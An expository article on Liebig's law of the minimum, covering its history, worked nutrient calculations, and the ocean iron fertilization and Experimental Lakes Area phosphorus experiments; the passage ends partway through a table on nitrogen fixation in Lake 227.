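# Liebig's law of the minimum: whether the scarcest input limits the growth of organisms and self-replicating machines

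## What the law of the minimum says

Under Liebig's law of the minimum, a principle of nineteenth-century agricultural chemistry, the required input in shortest supply relative to need sets the amount of growth, and adding other inputs has no effect. If a field lacks phosphorus, for example, adding potash does not increase its grain yield. Biologists later applied the law to lakes and oceans. Its logic extends to any replicator, meaning anything that copies itself from the materials and energy around it, whether a cell, a machine or a whole industry.

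Replicators need large amounts of a few inputs and traces of many others, and the bulk inputs are often easier to find. Taken literally, the law implies that a shortage of a trace ingredient can limit growth even when energy and bulk material are plentiful, however little of the ingredient is needed. But the law combines two different claims, and it assumes conditions that a replicator may be able to change.

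### Sprengel, Liebig and the formula

The German agronomist Carl Sprengel (1787–1859) arrived at the law by challenging the humus theory, then the leading account of plant nutrition. The theory held that plants lived on water-soluble extracts of decayed organic matter and that an internal "vital force" made whatever else they needed, including potassium and silicon. If so, a shortage of potassium in the soil should hardly matter. *On the Origin of the Theory of Mineral Nutrition of Plants* (van der Ploeg, Böhm and Kirkham, 1999) describes how Sprengel analysed humus extracts from several soils in 1826, found nitrates, sulfates, chlorides and phosphates in them, and concluded that these salts were the real food of plants.

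Sprengel stated the law in 1828, in a discussion of common salt as a fertilizer. Salt helped some fields but not others, and he reasoned that the others either had enough salt already or lacked something else. According to Sprengel, a plant that needs twelve substances will not grow if one is missing, and will grow poorly if the soil has too little of one.

Justus von Liebig, by then one of the most famous chemists in Europe, restated the law in three parts in 1855, the year *Principles of Agricultural Chemistry* appeared in English. First, if a necessary constituent is deficient or absent, the soil is barren for every crop that cannot live without it, even if all the others are present. Second, given equal atmospheric conditions, yields rise in direct proportion to the mineral nutrients in the manure. Third, adding more of the same minerals to a soil already rich in them will not raise the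 yield. On a graph, yield rises in a straight line with the scarce mineral and then stays flat. Liebig ignored Sprengel's complaints about borrowed ideas, and van der Ploeg and colleagues propose the name "Sprengel-Liebig Law of the Minimum" as a belated correction.

The law was one of fifty interlinked propositions about farming, as de Baar (1994) points out in *von Liebig's Law of the Minimum and plankton ecology (1899-1991)*. In 1899 the biologist Karl Brandt applied it to the sea, proposing that nitrogen limits plankton. Alexander Nathansohn objected in 1908 that plankton numbers reflect a changing balance between growth and losses. De Baar partly agrees with the doubters, arguing that a resemblance between plankton and crops does not justify applying the farm law directly. The same caution holds for factories, so the law is better treated as a hypothesis to test in each new case.

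In modern notation the hypothesis is short:

growth = min(S₁/q₁, S₂/q₂, …, Sₙ/qₙ)

Here S is the supply of an input and q is the amount of that input needed for one unit of growth. Each fraction S/q gives the growth that input would permit if all the others were unlimited, and the smallest fraction is the maximum growth possible. The input with the smallest fraction is the limiting input, the one that would increase growth if it alone were increased. "Scarcest" therefore means scarcest relative to need, not by weight or number of atoms.

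### A worked example: one kilogram of seawater

Using the formula requires knowing q, and oceanographers have good averages for marine plankton. The best known is Alfred Redfield's ratio of 106 atoms of carbon to 16 of nitrogen to 1 of phosphorus. It leaves out the trace metals that cells need. Ho (2007) credits François Morel and Robert Hudson with first proposing, in 1985, that marine algae also contain metals in fairly consistent proportions. In *The elemental composition of some marine phytoplankton*, Ho, Quigg and colleagues (2003) measured these proportions by growing fifteen species under identical conditions and analysing the cells by mass spectrometry. For every 1,000 atoms of phosphorus, the average cell material held 124,000 of carbon, 16,000 of nitrogen, 7.5 of iron, 0.80 of zinc, 0.38 of copper and 0.19 of cobalt, or about one cobalt atom for every 650,000 of carbon.

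The supplies in this example are those in surface water from the Drake Passage, between South America and Antarctica. Martin (1991), in *Iron, Liebig's Law, and the Greenhouse*, gives 24.8 micromoles of nitrate and 0.16 nanomoles of iron per kilogram. (A micromole is a millionth of a mole, the chemist's standard count of atoms, and a nanomole is a thousandth of a micromole.) The phosphorus figure below, 1.7 micromoles, is a round value chosen for illustration. Dividing each supply by the need that Ho and colleagues measured gives the amount of plankton, counted as carbon, that each element would allow.

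| Input | Supply in 1 kg of seawater | Need per mole of plankton carbon | Plankton carbon allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 24.8 micromoles | 0.129 moles | 192 micromoles |
| Phosphorus | 1.7 micromoles | 0.0081 moles | 211 micromoles |
| Iron | 0.16 nanomoles | 60 micromoles | 2.6 micromoles |

Iron limits growth by a wide margin. When growth stops at 2.6 micromoles of carbon, the plankton have used less than 2% of the nitrate. Doubling the nitrate or the phosphate would not increase the yield, but doubling the iron would double it to 5.3 micromoles. Adding more iron would keep raising the yield in proportion until the water held about 73 times its original amount of iron. Nitrogen would then become the limiting input, and more iron would have no effect.

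The nitrogen and phosphorus rows show why need matters as much as supply. The water holds almost fifteen times as much nitrogen as phosphorus, but plankton need sixteen times as much nitrogen, so the phosphorus would support slightly more plankton.

Martin did the same sum with a lower iron requirement, 15 micromoles per mole of carbon, and got a ceiling of about 10 micromoles of carbon, compared with about 160 for nitrate. *Some thoughts on the concept of colimitation* (Saito, Goepfert and Ritt, 2008) uses a still lower figure, 2.5 micromoles, to represent cells slightly short of metal. At that value, the Drake Passage water would allow 64 micromoles of carbon. Iron is therefore the limiting input under all three estimates, a prediction that oceanographers later tested by adding iron to the sea. But the ceiling varies by a factor of 24 depending on how much iron a cell is assumed to need,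 so the formula is much better at identifying the limiting input than at predicting the yield.

### A limit on the amount and a limit on the speed

The seawater calculation gives the amount of plankton the water can hold once the iron is gone. This is a stock limit, in which the amount of an input within reach caps the final amount of growth. A rate limit caps the speed of growth and is set by how fast an input can be obtained. Biologists usually trace the rate limit to the plant physiologist F. F. Blackman. In *Optima and Limiting Factors* (1905), he wrote that when a process such as photosynthesis depends on several separate factors, its rate is "limited by the pace of the 'slowest' factor" (quoted in Smith, *Limiting Factors in Photosynthesis*, 1938).

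Both limits are called limitation, which has caused a good deal of confusion. Falkowski, Greene and Geider (1992), in *Physiological Limitations on Phytoplankton Productivity in the Ocean*, argue that the distinction affects how production can be calculated. If nutrients cap only the stock of plankton, each cell's growth rate depends on light and temperature, and one can calculate production from those two and the amount of plankton, without nutrient data. If nutrients also slow each cell's growth, that calculation fails. A sparse population in nutrient-poor water is consistent with either case, since the cells may be dividing quickly on recycled nutrients or barely dividing.

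Microbiologists keep the two apart by measuring them separately. Monod (1949) defined the "total growth" of a bacterial culture, its maximum density minus its starting density, as one of three constants that characterise the culture. For speed, Monod's name is attached to another equation:

growth rate = maximum rate × S/(K + S)

S is now the concentration of the nutrient, and K is the concentration at which growth runs at half its maximum rate. Under the law of the minimum, growth with two nutrients runs at the lower of the rates calculated for each. If nitrogen alone would allow 90% of the maximum rate and iron alone 50%, growth runs at 50%.

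A rival rule multiplies the fractions and gives 45%. The gap between the rules is small for two nutrients but grows with the number of nutrients. With ten nutrients, each at 90% of sufficiency, the multiplicative rule would put growth at only 35%, which the algal physiologist Michael Droop raised as an objection. Saito and colleagues describe two sets of culture experiments that compared the rules, Droop's with phosphorus and vitamin B12 and G-Yull Rhee's with nitrogen and phosphorus. Both favoured the minimum rule. Saito and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with the resources a cell needs to build uptake machinery for two scarce nutrients at once. They suspect that cells need so little vitamin B12 that taking it up used too few resources to show an effect. *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum* (2021) treats the minimum formula as a crude approximation to the law of mass action, the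 general theory of reaction speeds.

One scarce input can limit first the growth rate and then the yield. In some of the laboratory cultures that Saito and colleagues discuss, a chemical buffer slowly releases cobalt and zinc into the water. Early on, the flask contains enough metal, but its slow release limits how fast the cells grow. Later, the population becomes too large for the buffer to supply, and the metal limits the yield.

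### Why exponential growth meets a stock limit early

A replicator with ample supplies grows exponentially, and exponential growth runs through a fixed stock in few steps. Suppose a starting population contains one unit of a scarce element, and the surroundings hold nine units more. When the population has absorbed everything it contains ten units, so it has grown tenfold. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of ten, or 3.3. In general,

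doublings = log₂(1 + stock/amount in the starting population)

A stock 99 times the starting need allows 6.6 doublings, and one a million times the starting need allows about 20. If each doubling takes a day, the larger stock runs out in less than three weeks.

Because of the same logarithm, extra stock prolongs growth only a little. Raising the stock from nine units to eighteen adds slightly less than one doubling. In the Drake Passage water, plankton that start with 0.29 micromoles of carbon have enough iron to add nine times that amount. They stop after 3.3 doublings. The nitrate would have allowed 9.4, so a ceiling 73 times higher adds only six doublings.

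An observer would also have little warning of the shortage. One doubling before the stock runs out, the population that started with nine units around it holds five units, and five of the original nine remain, which is more than half the stock.

If the scarce input keeps arriving at a steady rate, growth continues, but linearly. Suppose the population of ten units has used up its stock but receives enough of the scarce element each day to build one more unit. Instead of doubling every day, it takes ten days to double, then twenty, then forty.

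### The four assumptions

The steps so far treat q and S as fixed numbers, separate for each input. This assumes that the grower needs its inputs in fixed proportions, that no input can replace another, that the grower cannot increase its own supply, and that nothing is used twice.

The assumption of fixed proportions is the easiest to doubt. Across the fifteen species that Ho and colleagues grew, the content of most trace metals relative to phosphorus varied about twentyfold, and that of cadmium more than a hundredfold. The familiar 16 to 1 ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus also varies. *Redfield revisited*, an analysis of carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus in marine microalgae, found no support in laboratory data or in biochemistry for the idea that this ratio reflects a constraint on the cell. This variation matters because the growth a nutrient allows is its supply divided by the cell's need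 for it, so halving a cell's need for iron raises that limit exactly as much as doubling its supply.

Substitution means doing the same job with a different element or part, and it merges two fractions of the formula into one. Many algae, for example, can use either zinc or cobalt in an enzyme that helps them acquire carbon. Saito and colleagues calculated how much plankton each element in a litre of seawater could support in three ocean regions. Assuming that most algae can use only cobalt that is not bound to organic molecules, they found that cobalt was closer to limiting than iron in all three regions. They expect zinc to relieve much of the cobalt shortage.

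The assumption about free cobalt also shows that "supply" is hard to define. Organic molecules bind about 99% of the dissolved cobalt in these waters and about 99.9% of the iron. An organism with the right uptake system may reach the bound metal, probably by using some energy and materials, and its usable supply could then be a hundred times that of a neighbour in the same water. S therefore depends partly on the grower's equipment, and measuring what the water contains is not enough to determine it.

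Saito and colleagues compared their ceilings with the organic carbon that long-running surveys have measured near Bermuda and Hawaii. The surveys found somewhat more carbon than the water's dissolved inorganic nitrogen and phosphorus could account for. They point to several likely reasons, including currents that bring in nutrients, microbes that draw nitrogen from the air, and organic nutrients that the calculation left out. The calculation also ignores nutrients already inside living things, which return to the water as cells die or animals eat them. This recycling does not create atoms, so it cannot raise the limit that the nutrient stock sets on the amount alive at one time. It does let production continue under that limit, because new generations of cells reuse the same atoms.

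## Adding iron to the ocean

Plankton leave much of the nitrate and phosphate unused in three large parts of the ocean: the subarctic North Pacific, the equatorial Pacific and the Southern Ocean around Antarctica. Oceanographers call these high-nutrient, low-chlorophyll regions, because chlorophyll, the green pigment they use to estimate the amount of plankton, stays low there. The Drake Passage water in the worked example is typical, and its limiting input is iron according to the law of the minimum. But plankton could also be sparse because animals eat the cells as fast as they divide, or because wind stirs the water so deeply that the cells spend too long in the dark. Between 1993 and 2009, oceanographers tested the iron explanation directly by adding iron to patches of open sea.

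### Why seawater holds so little iron

Iron makes up about 5% of the Earth's crust by weight, yet surface water in these regions typically contains less than 0.2 nanomoles per litre, or roughly a hundredth of a milligram per tonne of water. Iron is so scarce there because the water contains oxygen. Ferrous iron, in which each atom has lost two electrons, dissolves fairly well, but in oxygenated seawater it soon loses a third electron. The resulting ferric iron reacts with water to form rust-like compounds that barely dissolve. These clump together or stick to particles and sink. The iron that stays dissolved is mainly held in solution by organic molecules.

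New iron reaches the ocean's surface from desert dust, coastal sediments and rising deep water. The deep water also brings nitrate and phosphate, which dissolve again when dead plankton decay. Iron dissolves again too, but some of it then sticks to particles and sinks, so the rising water carries too little iron for plankton to use all its nitrate. Dust can supply the missing iron, but little dust reaches the most remote waters. Iron can therefore be scarce in the sea even though it is abundant in rock.

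### Martin's bottles and the ice-age hypothesis

The biologist H. H. Gran suggested in 1931 that a lack of iron held back plankton in the Southern Ocean. The idea was forgotten for decades until John Martin, the American oceanographer whose Drake Passage figures appear in the worked example, helped revive it. In August 1987 Martin and his colleague Steve Fitzwater filled bottles with water from the subarctic North Pacific, added iron to some and kept them all on deck. Chlorophyll rose much more in the bottles with added iron. A year later Hein de Baar's group got a similar result with Southern Ocean water, in which iron particularly helped the larger diatoms, algae that build shells of silica.

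In 1990 Martin extended the argument to the ice ages. Air bubbles in polar ice show that the atmosphere held about 180 parts per million of carbon dioxide 20,000 years ago, compared with about 280 before the industrial revolution. Martin proposed that a dustier climate had brought more iron to the nutrient-rich regions, especially the Southern Ocean. Plankton there would have used more of the nitrate, and more carbon would have sunk into the deep sea.

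Critics objected that bottles shut out the larger animals that eat plankton, so plankton that bloom in a bottle may never bloom in the sea. *Synthesis of iron fertilization experiments* (de Baar, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) supports this objection by pointing out that plankton in the bottles without added iron also grew well beyond their density in the open water. Something besides iron, such as grazing or poor light, must therefore have been limiting them at sea. Although the bottles were good evidence that iron speeds up growth, they were only weak evidence that adding it to the sea would cause a bloom.

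### Fertilizing patches of open sea

Field experiments became practical when researchers learned to mark a patch of water with sulfur hexafluoride, a gas they could detect at very low concentrations and follow for about two weeks. The procedure changed little between experiments. The crew dissolved iron sulfate, a cheap farm fertilizer, in acidified seawater, pumped it into the ship's propeller wash, and then compared the patch with the surrounding water.

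In the first experiment, IronEx I, the team spread 450 kg of iron over 64 square kilometres of the equatorial Pacific in October 1993. Within a day, a fluorescence measure of how efficiently the cells use light rose from 0.3 to 0.6, close to the 0.65 or so typical of cells with plenty of iron. The cells had therefore been starved of iron, which limited their growth rate as well as their final number. Falkowski and colleagues drew this distinction between the two kinds of limit.

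The bloom was disappointing. Chlorophyll less than tripled, and the nitrate did not measurably fall. After four days the patch slid beneath neighbouring water to 30 to 35 metres, where there was less light. The dissolved iron had also dropped from 3.6 to 0.25 nanomoles per litre. The researchers could not tell whether a lack of light, iron or some other nutrient had limited the bloom, or whether animals were eating the plankton.

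In 1995, IronEx II used almost the same amount of iron in the same region, but the team split it into three doses over a week. Chlorophyll rose about 27-fold to 4 milligrams per cubic metre, and nitrate fell by 4 micromoles per litre from about 10. Diatoms increased nearly 70-fold in eight days, while the smallest algae did not double. Algae of all sizes made more pigment in response to the iron, so the rise in chlorophyll somewhat exaggerates the increase in living matter.

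In February 1999 the SOIREE experiment tested iron addition in the Southern Ocean. The team added about 1.7 tonnes of iron in four doses to a patch of 50 square kilometres. Chlorophyll rose eightfold over 13 days, more slowly than in IronEx II, where the surface layer was warm and shallow. The bloom was still visible in satellite images 40 days after the experiment began.

*Ocean iron fertilization experiments* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2018) compiles the results of these and later trials. The table below covers the twelve in high-nutrient, low-chlorophyll water. Silicate, the dissolved form of silicon that diatoms use for their shells, is in micromoles per litre, and chlorophyll is in milligrams per cubic metre.

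| Experiment | Region and year | Iron added (tonnes) | First patch (km²) | Days | Silicate at start | Chlorophyll, start to peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronEx I | Equatorial Pacific, 1993 | 0.45 | 64 | 10 | 3.9 | 0.24 to 0.65 |
| IronEx II | Equatorial Pacific, 1995 | 0.45 | 72 | 17 | 5.1 | 0.15–0.20 to 4.0 |
| SOIREE | Southern Ocean, 1999 | 1.7 | 50 | 13 | 10 | 0.25 to 2.0 |
| EisenEx | Southern Ocean, 2000 | 2.3 | 50 | 23 | 14 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
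| SEEDS I | North Pacific, 2001 | 0.35 | 80 | 13 | 32 | 0.8–0.9 to 21.8 |
| SOFeX North | Southern Ocean, 2002 | 1.7 | 225 | 40 | 2.5 | 0.15 to 2.6 |
| SOFeX South | Southern Ocean, 2002 | 1.3 | 225 | 28 | 63 | 0.3 to 3.8 |
| SERIES | North Pacific, 2002 | 0.49 | 77 | 25 | 14–16 | 0.35 to 5 |
| EIFEX | Southern Ocean, 2004 | 2.8 | 167 | 39 | 19 | 0.7 to 3.2 |
| SAGE | Southern Ocean, 2004 | 1.1 | 36 | 15 | 1 | 0.6 to 1.3 |
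| SEEDS II | North Pacific, 2004 | 0.49 | 64 | 26 | 36 | 0.8 to 3.0 |
| LOHAFEX | Southern Ocean, 2009 | 4.0 | 300 | 40 | 0.6–1.6 | 0.5 to 1.25 |

Chlorophyll at least doubled every time. In 2007 Boyd, Jickells and colleagues concluded in *Mesoscale Iron Enrichment Experiments 1993-2005* that such experiments had shown "unequivocally" that iron supply limits production. This supports the law's claim that the scarcest input limits growth. The law also predicts that yield rises in proportion to the scarce input until another one becomes limiting, but peak chlorophyll in the table does not rise in proportion to the iron added. LOHAFEX used more than eleven times as much iron as SEEDS I, yet its peak chlorophyll was about a seventeenth as high, so the amount of iron alone did not determine the size of these blooms.

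### Silicate as the next limit

Diatoms produced most of the large blooms, and they need silicate as well as nitrate. In IronEx II both fell by 4 micromoles per litre, and in SOIREE both fell by about 3, so these diatoms used the two in roughly equal amounts. The IronEx II water started with twice as much nitrate as silicate, so the minimum formula predicts that once iron was plentiful, the diatoms would run short of silicate first. By the eighth day silicate was down to 1.1 micromoles per litre, and the bloom began to decline at about that time.

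The two SOFeX patches of 2002 lay along the same line of longitude, on either side of the Polar Front, where the silicate content of the surface water changes sharply. If diatoms took up silicate and nitrate at a one-to-one ratio, the northern patch had enough silicate for them to use about 11% of its nitrate. In the southern patch, where silicate was abundant, nitrate would have run out first. The southern bloom removed more nitrate, 3.5 micromoles per litre compared with 1.4 in the north. Yet chlorophyll rose about 17-fold in the north and 13-fold in the south, which one would not expect if a lack of silicate had simply stopped growth.

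Ocean mixing eased the shortage by bringing silicate into the northern patch from outside, and the diatoms' share of the plankton rose from 16% to 44%. The other 56% belonged to groups that do not build silica shells. They need practically no silicate, so the minimum formula must leave silicate out when it is applied to them. A silicate shortage therefore limits diatoms, but it limits the plankton as a whole only if no other group can take their place.

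The amount of silicate that diatoms need also varies. In EIFEX, silicate fell by 11 micromoles per litre and nitrate by 1.6, a ratio of about seven to one, because species with thick shells made up a growing share of the bloom. Anyone using the one-to-one ratio would have greatly overestimated how much nitrate those diatoms could use.

Even where silicate did run low, it may not have been the only shortage. In SERIES, chlorophyll rose for 17 days and began to fall on the 18th, as silicate dropped below 2 micromoles per litre. By then, dissolved iron had already returned to its natural level, after about day 10, and the cells' efficiency at using light had fallen again. Yoon and colleagues similarly attribute the decline of IronEx II to grazing together with a shortage of silicate, iron or both. To show that silicate alone was limiting growth, researchers would have had to add silicate to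 part of the patch while keeping the iron high.

### Grazing and light

LOHAFEX, an Indian and German experiment, used more iron than any other. Its team added two doses of 2 tonnes each, 18 days apart, to water in a slowly rotating eddy. The water held almost no silicate, and diatoms stayed below 5% of the plankton. Smaller algae grew, but animals and bacteria consumed much of what they produced, and chlorophyll peaked at only 1.25 milligrams per cubic metre. EIFEX, five years earlier, used a similar eddy that had ample silicate and plenty of diatoms from the start. Diatoms made up about 97% of that bloom. After four weeks they began to clump together and sink, and at least half of the material that the iron had produced reached a depth of 1,000 metres.

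The comparison suggests why the smaller algae did not replace the diatoms. The main predators of small algae are single-celled animals that can multiply almost as fast as their prey. Diatoms are harder for these animals to eat, and the larger animals that do eat them, such as small crustaceans called copepods, take weeks to produce a new generation. A diatom bloom can therefore grow faster than its predators for a while. In IronEx II, by contrast, grazers kept the amount of small algae nearly constant even though the iron had improved the algae's condition.

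The law of the minimum doesn't account for grazing, because grazing is not an input. Nathansohn's point about growth and losses applies here. If losses rise as much as growth, adding iron gives grazers more food but doesn't increase the amount of plankton.

SEEDS I and II come close to a controlled test of grazing. They took place at almost the same site and season, with similar nutrients, but SEEDS II had nearly five times the mass of copepods. Its chlorophyll peaked at 3 milligrams per cubic metre, compared with almost 22 in SEEDS I. Part of this sevenfold difference is due to dilution. The wind-stirred surface layer, or mixed layer, was 28 metres deep at the start of SEEDS II, compared with 8.5 metres in SEEDS I, and would have diluted the same amount of plankton about threefold. Grazing and light would have to account for the remaining difference, which is roughly twofold.

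The depth of the mixed layer affects light as well as dilution. Plankton drift up and down with the water, so in a deep mixed layer they spend more of the day in dim light. Across eight experiments, de Baar and colleagues found that peak chlorophyll and the carbon plankton took up per atom of iron were both lower when the mixed layer was deeper. During EisenEx, two storms helped deepen this layer from less than 50 metres to almost 100, and 2.3 tonnes of iron produced only a modest bloom.

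Light's effect on the total amount of plankton is less certain. SEEDS I and EIFEX differed sevenfold in peak chlorophyll per cubic metre, but Yoon and colleagues calculate that both reached about 250 milligrams per square metre over the whole mixed layer. Buesseler, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *The case for ocean iron fertilization field trials*, also note that the total plankton under each square metre increased by similar amounts in very different settings. A deep mixed layer clearly dilutes a bloom, but the evidence that it also reduces the total amount of plankton rests mainly on the carbon uptake per atom of iron.

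### How much carbon a tonne of iron supports

One tonne of iron contains about 17,900 moles. The plankton cells that Ho and colleagues measured contained, on average, about 16,500 carbon atoms per iron atom, so the tonne could supply cells containing 295 million moles of carbon, or about 3,550 tonnes. With the lower iron requirements used by Martin and by Saito and colleagues, the same tonne could support far more carbon. The following table compares these upper limits with the field measurements.

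| Basis | Carbon atoms per iron atom | Carbon per tonne of iron |
|---|---|---|
| Iron requirement in Ho and colleagues' cultures | 16,500 | 3,550 tonnes |
| Martin's lower requirement | 67,000 | 14,000 tonnes |
| Saito and colleagues' requirement for slightly starved cells | 400,000 | 86,000 tonnes |
| Measured carbon uptake, eight experiments | 5,600 | 1,200 tonnes |
| Measured carbon sinking out of the surface, experiments | 1,000–8,000 | 215–1,700 tonnes |
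| Highest estimate of sinking carbon near natural iron sources | 174,000 | 37,000 tonnes |

The uptake figure comes from de Baar and colleagues, and the figures for sinking carbon come from Buesseler and colleagues. Measured uptake was about a third of the lowest ceiling and less than 2% of the highest. Most of the gap probably comes from iron that never reached a cell. In SOIREE, researchers could not account for about 70% of the added iron after 13 days, and Buesseler and colleagues put the usual loss at more than 75%. If only a quarter of the iron remained available, each available iron atom supported about 22,000 carbon atoms, a figure between Ho's and Martin's.

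This is only a rough reconciliation. Some blooms were still growing when the ships left, and plankton with plenty of iron may store more than they need. Mixing also kept diluting the patches. The SOIREE patch grew from 50 to about 250 square kilometres in 13 days, losing iron and plankton at its edges while gaining nitrate and silicate. A small patch therefore runs short of iron sooner, and of the other nutrients later, than a very large one would.

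### Iron from islands, ash and smoke

Natural sources avoid some of these problems because they supply iron over longer periods or larger areas. The waters around the Kerguelen and Crozet islands in the Southern Ocean receive iron from the islands and the shallow seabed, and support more plankton than the iron-poor water nearby. Research cruises there produced the highest carbon estimate in the table, more than twenty times the best experimental figure. Buesseler and colleagues suggest that much of the difference is because the experiments lost iron rapidly. A ship adds more iron within hours than the water can keep dissolved, while a seabed supplies it slowly enough for plankton to take up a larger share.

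In 2008 the Kasatochi volcano in Alaska's Aleutian Islands dropped ash on the northeast Pacific, and surface chlorophyll doubled over 1.5 to 2 million square kilometres. The largest patch in any experiment had spread to about 2,400 square kilometres. Buesseler and colleagues cite an estimate that the bloom caused an extra 10 million tonnes of carbon to sink out of the surface water in one growing season.

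Smoke from Australia's wildfires of 2019–20 set off an even larger bloom in the ocean. High production continued for almost nine months after the smoke stopped delivering iron, because many generations of plankton reused the iron already in the water. The evidence is less direct than in the experiments. Satellites recorded the chlorophyll, but the estimate of 150 to 300 million tonnes of extra sinking carbon comes from models, and smoke can carry nutrients other than iron.

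### Plans for a larger trial

No experiment has yet followed a very large artificial patch from its first dose until the water returned to normal. Exploring Ocean Iron Solutions, a research consortium, wants to do so, mainly to find out whether adding iron could remove useful amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. In 2024 Scientific American reported that the group hoped to begin as soon as 2026, across up to 10,000 square kilometres of the northeast Pacific. Buesseler and colleagues published a smaller design in February 2026, which would add 10 to 50 tonnes of iron to a patch 30 to 50 kilometres on each side.

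They chose the northeast Pacific partly because its currents should keep the patch together and because SERIES and the Kasatochi ash had both produced blooms there. The Southern Ocean has more unused nitrate, but international rules and difficult logistics make it far riskier for a first large experiment, according to the oceanographer Margaret Leinen, quoted in Bigelow Laboratory for Ocean Sciences' *Scientists Make Case for Ocean Iron Fertilization Field Trials* (2026). The Pacific trial also needs a permit from the US Environmental Protection Agency and must meet the research criteria of the treaties on ocean dumping.

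In May 2026, *Dusting the rust off ocean iron fertilization research studies for mCDR* (Morris, Buesseler and colleagues) still described the trials as a future step. That September, the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution announced a coalition to coordinate such work and set common standards (*New international coalition establishes shared principles for responsible research into ocean iron-based carbon removal*).

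Buesseler and colleagues expect 1,000 to 10,000 atoms of carbon to sink for each atom of iron added, about the same range as before. The earlier ships stayed for 10 to 40 days, but the planned trial would follow the patch for at least three to six months, long enough to record the bloom's decline as well as its growth. Repeated trials could also test whether one large dose or a series of smaller ones through the growing season sends more carbon into the deep sea.

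## Phosphorus in lakes

Lakes have provided much longer tests of the law of the minimum than the ocean has, because researchers can fertilize a whole small lake every summer for decades. A fertilized patch of ocean drifts and mixes with the water around it, and no ship followed an iron experiment for more than 40 days. In some lakes, the limiting input depended on how long the experiment had run.

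The practical problem was eutrophication, the over-enrichment of water with nutrients. It feeds dense algal blooms that cloud the lake. When the algae die and sink, their decay uses up the oxygen in deep water and can kill fish. Many of the worst blooms consist of cyanobacteria, photosynthetic bacteria also called blue-green algae.

### Detergents and the carbon theory

By the 1960s scientists agreed that human activity was making algal blooms worse, but not on which nutrient was responsible. They suspected phosphorus, nitrogen and carbon, because algae contain far more of these than the water does. A 1967 symposium of the US National Academy of Sciences reached no consensus. In 1971 the International Joint Commission, which advises Canada and the United States on shared waters, recommended controlling phosphorus. People supplied a larger share of the phosphorus entering Lakes Erie and Ontario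 than of the nitrogen, and treatment plants could remove phosphorus cheaply.

Phosphate from household detergents then made up about half of the phosphorus that people in Canada added to the lower Great Lakes, and about 70% of what people in the United States added. As Schindler, Carpenter and colleagues (2016) recount in *Reducing Phosphorus to Curb Lake Eutrophication is a Success*, the detergent industry feared a ban and publicized papers that blamed carbon for algal growth instead. If carbon was the limiting input, taking phosphate out of detergents would not reduce it. A Canadian research magazine summarized these papers in an issue titled "We Hung Phosphorus Without a Fair Trial", with a noose on the cover. David Schindler was a leading participant in the dispute, so this is one side's account. The carbon theory had some evidence, since algae in bottles of lake water often grew better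 with extra carbon.

### Lake 227 and the carbon in the air

In the late 1960s the Canadian government obtained the use of more than 50 small lakes in northwestern Ontario, which are now called the Experimental Lakes Area. Schindler's team chose Lake 227, which covers five hectares, because its concentration of dissolved inorganic carbon was only 2 to 3% of that in the lower Great Lakes. A shortage of carbon was therefore more likely to prevent an algal bloom there than almost anywhere else.

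The team began adding phosphate and nitrate to Lake 227 in June 1969. From 1970 the yearly dose was about 25 kg of phosphorus and 308 kg of nitrogen, or 0.5 and 6.2 grams per square metre. Schindler (1974), in *Eutrophication and Recovery in Experimental Lakes*, reports that the lake turned into "a teeming, green soup" within weeks. Unfertilized lakes nearby had 1 to 5 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre in midsummer. Lake 227 often had more than 100, and briefly reached 300.

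The minimum formula gives the wrong answer here if it is applied only to the carbon already in the water, which was about 600 micrograms per litre before fertilization. Redfield's ratio is about 40 grams of carbon per gram of phosphorus, so the fertilized lake, with about 42 micrograms of phosphorus per litre, had enough phosphorus for plankton containing roughly 1,700 micrograms of carbon per litre. If the dissolved carbon had been the whole supply, the bloom would have stopped at about a third of that. But as the algae used it up, more carbon dioxide entered from the air. The bottle tests had shut out this supply, much as Martin's bottles had shut out grazing animals.

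*Eutrophication of lakes cannot be controlled by reducing nitrogen input* (Schindler, Hecky and colleagues, 2008) reports that carbon scarcity did slow daily photosynthesis for most of the summer, but the mass of algae kept rising until phosphorus ran short. Carbon therefore limited the rate of growth, while phosphorus limited the stock of algae. Bottle experiments lasting a few days measure the rate limit, but lake managers usually want to know what limits the stock.

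### Taking phosphorus away

In 1973 the team hung a vinyl curtain across the narrow middle of Lake 226, sealing it into the mud and fastening it to the bedrock. Over the season both halves received 3.16 grams of nitrogen and 6.05 grams of carbon per square metre, the carbon as sugar. Only the northeast half received phosphorus, at 0.59 grams per square metre. By 4 September a bloom of the cyanobacterium *Anabaena* covered that half, while the other still had about the same amount and kinds of algae as before. IISD, the institute that now runs the site, credits the aerial photograph of the two halves with helping to strengthen phosphorus rules in Canada and elsewhere.

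The results were less clear in later years. *Phytoplankton Community Responses to Nutrient Addition in Lake 226, Experimental Lakes Area* covers eight years, in which the average mass of algae was 4 to 8 times the unfertilized level in the half with phosphorus and 2 to 4 times that level in the half without it. Schindler (2012), in *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes*, argues that phosphorus leaked past the curtain several times and that a forest fire washed more into the lake. This is plausible, but it means that the later data cannot rule out some response to nitrogen and carbon, so the first summer is the cleaner comparison.

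The Lake 304 experiment tested the step a regulator would take, which is to cut off phosphorus alone. For two years the team added phosphorus, nitrogen and carbon, and algae bloomed. In 1973 they stopped adding phosphorus but kept adding the other two, and chlorophyll fell almost to its original level that year. When they resumed adding phosphorus in 1975, chlorophyll rose again.

### When the nitrogen stopped

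By the same ratio, algae need about 7 grams of nitrogen for each gram of phosphorus. The fertilizer for the northeast half of Lake 226 supplied only 5.4 grams, so nitrogen should have run out first. Nitrogen gas makes up 78% of the air and dissolves in water, but most algae cannot use it. *Anabaena* avoids a nitrogen shortage by nitrogen fixation, which turns the gas into ammonium that cells can use.

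Schindler's team then spent decades testing how far nitrogen fixation could replace fertilizer. In Lake 227 they cut the nitrogen dose by almost two-thirds in 1975 and stopped adding nitrogen in 1990, while keeping phosphorus roughly constant. The figures below come from Schindler and colleagues.

| Years | Nitrogen added (kg per year) | Phosphorus added (kg per year) | Total nitrogen in the water (micrograms per litre) | Nitrogen fixed (grams per square metre per year) |
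|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1974 | 249–308 | 21–25 | 825 | negligible |
| 1975–1989 | 110 | 20–24 | about 1,200 from 1978 | 0.5–0.6 by the late 1980s |
| 1990–2005 | 0 | 24–32 | slow fall to about 800 | about 1 after 1996, about 2 in 2004–05 |

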